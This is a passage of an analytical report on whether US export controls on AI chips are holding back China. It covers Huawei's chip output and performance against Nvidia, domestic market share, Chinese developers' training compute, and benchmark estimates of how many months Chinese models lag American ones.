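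CXMT's incentives may slow its move to HBM. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose more than sevenfold from a year earlier to 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), partly because ordinary memory had become so expensive (Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026)). At these prices, CXMT gives up very profitable sales for every production line it moves to HBM, though the government could order or pay it to switch.

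Foundry capacity matters more for Huawei's smaller rivals. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, reported third-quarter revenue of 3.53 billion yuan; analysts had expected about 6.26 billion. Lianhe Zaobao, citing Bloomberg, attributes the company's trouble to limited manufacturing capacity and a shortage of memory chips. SMIC was running close to full capacity in the same quarter, and its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the industry expects a severe shortage in 2027 that will last until at least mid-2028 (Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026)). SMIC seems to have enough advanced capacity to make as many Ascend chips as Huawei can fit with memory, but perhaps not enough to supply other chip designers as well.

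### Performance against Nvidia's chips

TPP puts the Chinese and American chips on one scale. The Ascend figures come from Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's data.

| Chip | First year of volume sales | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | About 54,000 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | About 140,000 | 22 |
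| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | About 12,000 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2026 | About 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | About 8,000 | 4 |

Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about a third less computing power than its best chip of 2025. According to Epoch AI, this is because Huawei can no longer rely on TSMC, so it made the dies smaller to get more working ones from SMIC, whose process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the one TSMC uses for Rubin.

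Press comparisons can rate the chip more highly. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, but also estimates that it has 2.8 times the performance of the H20. These claims conflict, because 2.8 H20s have only about 42% of the computing power of one H100.

The gap is probably wider in practice than the specifications suggest. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with about 77% by its specifications. Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's, and Wang said that Huawei's AI chips have 5,270 monthly active developers.

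Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, providing about 300 H100-equivalents, while a single Nvidia rack of 72 B300s provides about 245. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with such systems, although Huawei has not published measurements that would show how well thousands of its chips work together.

Huawei has also moved the launch of the Ascend 960DT forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year (The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026)). Each generation has roughly double the computing power of the last, so the 960 should match the H200. By then, Nvidia's best chip will be about 17 times as powerful as the Ascend 950, according to Epoch AI's figures.

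### Revenue and market share at home

Chinese chipmakers' sales are growing quickly. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025 and reports that the company expects about $12 billion in 2026. Cambricon's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose 107% to 9.53 billion yuan, or about $1.4 billion (ITHome's *寒武纪 2026 年第三季度归母净利润 14.04 亿元，同比增长 147.74%* (2026)). MetaX and Moore Threads, two newer designers of graphics chips, each had revenue of about 1.5 billion yuan in the third quarter, up 367% and 1,774% respectively from small bases. The three companies' combined revenue that quarter was about $1 billion, less than half of what Nvidia received for licensed Hopper chips in roughly the same months.

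Huawei's $12 billion revenue figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's production estimate of 1.5 million chips. Together they imply an average price of $8,000 per chip, but Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, 320,000 950DTs would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other chips. Either Huawei sells fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates, or it charges less, or its revenue figure excludes chips that it uses in its own cloud business.

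IDC's shipment count is the most widely quoted measure of market share. According to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026), a Reuters story, companies shipped 2.008 million AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia had 34%, Huawei 28%, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000.

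Those 678,000 chips cannot all be licensed AI chips. Even at the H20's price of about $12,000 each, they would have cost $8.1 billion, but Nvidia sold less than $890 million of Hopper chips to China in the quarter to July and small amounts in the quarter before. IDC did not say which products it counted or whether they include smuggled B200s and B300s. It may also count workstation cards in servers, or chips that Nvidia sold to server builders much earlier. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast by analysts at the broker Bernstein that Nvidia's share could fall to 8%, from 66% in 2024, but this may therefore describe a different market. IDC's share also counts every chip equally, although a smuggled B300 has almost seven times the computing power of an Ascend 950.

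### Shortage or substitution

Experts who read these numbers disagree about whether the controls are working. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that shutting out American chips gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow before it expands abroad. In remarks prepared for Congress on 1 December 2026, he warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier (IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*). McGuire writes that Huawei is falling further behind and that this is evidence the controls work. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also opposes selling American chips to China and, contrary to Huang, has argued that the sales would boost China's domestic chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

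Without controls on Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies would probably have much more computing power. China provided 19% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025, and the same share of its 2026 output would be 4.4 million H100-equivalents. The additions that can be estimated for this year total about 1.7 million: 880,000 from Huawei, at most 120,000 from licensed Hopper chips and about 700,000 from the data centres in Johor and Batam. Smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers would narrow the gap of 2.7 million but probably not close it.

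Huang's market estimate supports this calculation. At $16,000 per H100-equivalent, 4.4 million would cost about $70 billion. His figure of $50 billion for 2025, with 50% growth, gives $75 billion for 2026. The sales he says Nvidia has lost roughly correspond to the computing power his opponents say China has gone without. Both numbers are probably too high, because Beijing might have limited imports anyway and Chinese cloud companies have smaller budgets. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in data centres, though he attributes the difference mainly to the chip shortage.

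Chinese buyers pay nearly double the American price for a B300 server. This is independent evidence of a shortage, since they would not pay that much if domestic chips were a good substitute.

Those prices also support part of Huang's argument. Epoch AI estimates that at American prices, a B300 delivers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as a 950DT. At $1 million for a server of eight, the B300 delivers about as much per dollar as the 950DT does at Epoch AI's assumed chip price. The controls have therefore removed most of Nvidia's price advantage inside China, giving customers one less reason to avoid Huawei. Epoch AI thinks the controls hold Huawei back but says they could also help it, because Chinese developers who move work onto Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's software that the company can fix.

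Huawei's sales without the controls would have depended on which ones were removed. If Washington had allowed Nvidia's chips into China but kept its limits on chipmaking machines, foundries and memory, Huawei would have faced much stronger competition. According to Malay Mail, Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, which together have more than twice the computing power of all the Ascends Huawei will make this year. Huawei would still have made about as many chips, because memory limited its production, and it would have sold many of them to state bodies that prefer domestic products. But it would have earned less on each chip and had less to invest.

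Without export controls, Huawei could have kept buying processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. The 910C, which it built with such parts, is still its most powerful chip. So the claim that export controls strengthened Huawei can apply only to the ban on chip sales. The controls on its suppliers have weakened it, and toolmakers' large sales to China have not yet made up for that loss.

China's own import restrictions make it harder to tell what the US chip ban has done. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Beijing's refusal to import the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win access to better chips. Washington then allowed the far stronger H200, and Beijing restricted that too. This counts against his explanation, unless Beijing was holding out for Blackwell chips, and it suggests that the government would have protected Huawei to some extent in any case. Industry observers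 quoted in the state newspaper Global Times say the move to domestic chips is now irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. Hygon, which makes server processors as well as AI chips, says the move is now driven mainly by the market rather than by policy (Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026)). Both statements suit Chinese chipmakers, which want customers to stop waiting for Nvidia.

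The data are good enough to show a shortage. Huawei makes about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, a gap too large to be explained by any plausible error in the estimates. It is not yet clear whether the ban on chip sales has sped up the switch to Chinese chips. Huawei's shipments rose by up to 90% in the year after Washington stopped H20 sales, which is consistent with Huang's argument. But Huawei had acquired the TSMC processors and most of the foreign memory for those chips before the ban, demand for AI was growing everywhere, and Beijing was steering customers towards domestic products.

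Whether China can supply its own market and export AI chips depends on what its factories can make by about 2030. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, China's memory makers expand their HBM production eighteenfold from the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Production on that scale could supply much of the Chinese market and leave chips for export. Huawei is already exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, The Straits Times reports, but it cannot yet make enough Ascend chips for its customers in China.

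## What Chinese AI developers say and what their models show

The controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI developers, so the most direct evidence of how well they work is the models those developers have built. Three of the leading developers are the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai, which makes the GLM models). The others belong to the internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

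### Statements about chips, and the money behind them

Tencent has said more than most Chinese AI developers because it answers analysts' questions every quarter. On 18 November 2026, two days after BIS released the remote-access rule, its president, Martin Lau, said on a call that the rule would probably slow the company's next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. On the same call, its strategy chief, James Mitchell, said cloud revenue would hardly suffer. Tencent's cloud mostly runs finished models (inference), and he said a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips could now do that work.

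Tencent's shares had fallen the day before, so Mitchell had reason to reassure investors. Lau's admission is more credible because it was unwelcome news, although a delay is easier to defend if Washington caused it. HK01, a Hong Kong news site, reports that Lau also did not rule out working with partners abroad to get advanced chips.

Tencent's accounts are better evidence than its managers' remarks. Tencent (2025) reported that its capital spending fell 24% in the third quarter of 2025, to 13.0 billion yuan. It generated 58.5 billion yuan of free cash flow that quarter and held 102.4 billion yuan more cash than debt, so it was evidently not short of money. According to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*, the company said at the time that chip shortages were holding back its cloud business.

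Spending then rose to 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, 52.8 billion in the second and 81.4 billion (about $12.2 billion) in the third. Tencent also paid suppliers in advance for computing power. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) gives Tencent's free cash flow as minus 69.1 billion yuan, or plus 16.9 billion without these prepayments, so the prepayments came to about 86 billion yuan. Sixfold spending buys less than six times the computing power, because Chinese buyers pay nearly double the American price for the best Nvidia servers and memory has become expensive everywhere. But Tencent has clearly found sellers, and it expects to spend at about this rate through 2027.

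Alibaba pledged in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI over three years. That averages about 32 billion a quarter, well under half of what Tencent spends now. ByteDance says less in public. Both it and Alibaba applied for H200s in South-East Asia, which suggests that neither thought Chinese chips were enough.

Researchers tend to be more pessimistic than managers. In January 2026 Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team put the chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at no more than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*. Lin may have said this because he wanted a bigger budget or looser controls. Such motives are a less likely explanation for DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model. Its researchers wrote that the model knows less about the world than the best closed models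 because they trained it with less computing power, and that they planned a larger run.

Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie was far more optimistic than Lin. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that China would match Anthropic's best model, Fable 5, by early 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Tang had a lot to gain from optimism. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January at a value of $7 billion, was worth $65 billion by July, and planned a second listing in Shanghai. The two forecasts are compatible, because Lin was talking about overtaking American companies and Tang about matching a model that already existed.

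Some developers have rationed computing power. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from programmers for almost three weeks in February 2025, citing a lack of server capacity, and then offered discounts of up to 75% for use at night. Citing Reuters, Ahmed (2026) reports a delay at Zhipu in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. These signs alone do not show that export controls are the cause, because a sudden rush of users also overloads American companies and Nvidia is short of chips worldwide.

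But Zhipu sold GLM-5.2 for less than a tenth of the price of Fable 5, which would be odd if its computing capacity were very scarce. Competition is the likelier reason for the low price. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence describes a "brutal price war" among more than 1,100 Chinese language models and thinks the industry could lose money until 2030.

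### What the training runs used

DeepSeek has published the clearest figures. According to its December 2024 report on V3, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 more chip-hours on H800s. V3 is an example of what Chinese engineers could do with chips that the October 2022 rule did not block.

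A rule of thumb gives the number of operations in a training run:

operations = 6 × N × T

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a piece of text), and T is the number of tokens in the training data. The six comes from two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of the network for each token, in this case 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. With 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all the parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as many operations, though it would also have produced a somewhat better model.

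Epoch AI estimates training runs in this way and also scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Release | Training operations (× 10²⁴) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.4 | 136.5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
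| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 15 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

Epoch AI labels its estimates of the computing power used for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative. But even if the estimate for Grok 4 is several times too high, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored within about two points of Grok 4 using a small fraction of the computing power.

Training one good model of this kind therefore takes few chips by national standards. The V3 run averaged about 340 trillion operations per second on each H800. The H200 has the same peak speed, so at that pace 10,000 H200s could complete a run the size of Qwen3-Max's in about 51 days. Several Chinese internet companies each reportedly obtained that many H200s in 2026.

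### Training on Huawei chips

In 2025 DeepSeek tried to develop its next flagship model on chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the results were not good enough and that DeepSeek switched to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training.

DeepSeek's V4 model came out in April 2026. According to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*, DeepSeek said V4 could use Huawei chips for inference, but two people in the semiconductor industry said DeepSeek had still trained it on Nvidia chips. V4 was a success for Huawei in running models, but it doesn't show whether Huawei's chips can train one from scratch.

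The first sign of progress in training came in June, when the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train the 1.6-trillion-parameter version of V4 (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. That earlier stage, pre-training, usually needs more chips working in step for longer. Huawei is based in Shenzhen, so the city's government had reason to publicise the result. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote at the time that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

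DeepSeek has since turned to Huawei's Ascend chips. In September it released Ascend software that the two companies had tuned on a machine with 128 Ascend 950s, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026). Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on domestic chips was a priority and that Huawei might deliver training chips from the fourth quarter, The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports. DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026).

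Liang told investors something Beijing also wants to hear, but DeepSeek may have to rely on Huawei anyway. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) argue that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", while Huawei has no leading model developer of its own to show what its chips can do. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, perhaps by 2027.

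Huawei should be able to supply enough chips. An Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H800, so a training run the size of DeepSeek V3's would take roughly 4,000 of them for two months, and Huawei is making about a million this year. V5 will be larger, but the harder problem is keeping thousands of chips working together without errors. The 2025 attempt could have failed at this for reasons that don't appear in chip specifications.

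### How many months behind

Testers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months. They find the American model that scored about as well as a new Chinese one and count the time between the two releases.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, uses a method from school examinations. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

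p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. By this method CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, on a par with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with American models only two months old.

Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On one set of school mathematics problems, V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96%, because the problems had become too easy to separate them. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is part of the government that wrote the controls, but it had committed to its tests in advance. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found the same pattern, calculating that Chinese models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight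 to ten months on private ones, Hindustan Times reports.

The gap then narrowed. CAISI judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be level with an American model from December 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best downloadable models four to seven months behind in hacking skills, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. More recently, Barry measured Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in an Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

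| Chinese model | Release | Tester | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI, general ability | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI, general ability | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI, hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | April to June 2026 | UK institute, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Barry, hacking | 6 to 7 |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model announced on 16 July, prompted the strongest claims. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead might have collapsed. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked K3 third in the world. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published.

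In government tests, however, K3 trailed the best American models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By mid-September, K3 had dropped to ninth place in Artificial Analysis's ranking as American companies released new models (Associated Press, *China Closes the Technology Gap With the US*, 2026).

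Autumn measurements of the gap between Chinese and American models disagree. Lea calculated in October that the best Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, trailed Anthropic's best by 3% on LiveBench (81.1 points to 83.4), down from 9% in May. In late November, Ahmed reports, Artificial Analysis scored Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, and he estimates that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Artificial Analysis had changed its method, so these scores cannot be compared with K3's in July. The larger gap is more believable because LiveBench consists mostly of questions and puzzles, on which the leading models now score alike, while longer tasks separate them much better. On a test of extended programming, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 13 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 26 (Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico*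 (2026)).

Over a longer period the gap has fluctuated without a clear trend. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. By its scoring, Chinese models stayed at about 145 points from July to December 2025, while the best American score rose from 147 to 154. In May, Epoch AI reported that the best downloadable models, most of them Chinese, had trailed by four months on average since January 2026.

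These swings are partly noise. American scores rose by about one point a month in 2025, and the margin of error on a single model is about three points, so any one measurement could be off by about three months. The swings also depend on release timing, since the gap looks smallest just after a Chinese release and grows until the next one.

### What a small gap can hide

Lea concludes that China's gains raise doubts about the usefulness of the controls. But Chinese developers have had ways to keep up besides using chips inside China, so that conclusion doesn't necessarily follow.

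Chinese companies prefer the explanation that they use efficient methods, such as mixture-of-experts models and running chips at lower numerical precision. The controls may have encouraged such work. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that after 2022 Chinese research shifted, relative to other countries' research, towards methods that need less computing power. But the AI boom began at about the same time and could have caused some of the shift.

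Efficient methods let a Chinese company reach a given level of capability sooner and more cheaply, but they do not obviously shrink the American lead, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American companies can apply them to far more chips. These methods do little to undermine the controls if Washington's aim is to stay ahead, but they do a lot if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities out of China altogether. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

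A still cheaper method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one and so benefits from computing power that someone else paid for. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts said this was not the only explanation for their progress (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Exame reports that Anthropic, a competitor that supports the controls, has accused Moonshot of distilling its models. China denies the American accusations. Distillation would help to explain why Chinese models follow American ones within months without passing them, since a model gains little from training on the answers of one it has already matched.

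Chinese developers also buy similar training material legally. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes American data companies selling practice environments to Chinese developers, and attributes part of Zhipu's success to concentrating on the most valuable uses. Zhipu's flagship models handle only text. A narrow model can look closer to the frontier on a coding test than it would across the full range of tasks American models handle.

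The leading Chinese models still rely heavily on American hardware, including H800s bought before the ban, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. They show how well Chinese developers do with a limited supply of Nvidia chips, rather than how well they would do if the controls worked as intended.

Export controls do not explain the whole gap between American and Chinese AI developers. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and that Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times China's disclosed total, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The Chinese total leaves out much state funding.

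The French company Mistral offers a rough comparison. It can buy any chip Nvidia sells, yet its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139.4 of a Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released eight days earlier. Access to chips isn't sufficient, and it is also tied to talent and money. Qian reports that the chip shortage makes Chinese companies less attractive to researchers, who have less freedom to try out ideas. The race to build chatbots began after the controls did, so there is no earlier period to compare with.

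### Why the controls could bite later

A chip works for years after its purchase, so a ban on sales reduces a country's computing power only gradually. In the meantime, the largest training runs keep growing. If each chip worked as fast as in the V3 run, 100,000 H800s would need almost six months for a run as large as Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's was. Few Chinese companies could assemble that many chips, and Tencent's attempt to lease 100,000 from Oracle fell through.

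Before the final run, developers test many ideas on a smaller scale, and a company with fewer chips tests fewer of them. Post-training also needs more computing power than it used to. According to Qian, SemiAnalysis estimates that it took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026. Post-training may suit Chinese chips better than pre-training does, because much of it is having the model produce answers.

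Running a model for many users takes far more chips than training one. Tencent's assistant WorkBuddy processes over 100 trillion tokens a day. In early 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that it had processed 776 billion tokens in a day on an average of about 1,800 H800s. At that rate, WorkBuddy would need about 230,000 H800s. The real number must be much lower, because assistants reread the same text many times and can fetch most of it from storage. But even a tenth as many would be 11 times the number DeepSeek used to train V3, and Tencent would need them every day.

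Yet Tencent expects the new rule to hurt its model training, not its cloud business. A user's request runs on a small group of chips, so a company can serve more users by adding more weak chips. In training, thousands of chips must exchange results at every step, and one slow link delays the rest. Controls on the best chips therefore hurt training first, while everyday use depends more on the total number of chips China can get. Huawei's growing output eases the limit on quantity, but only as long as it grows as fast as demand.
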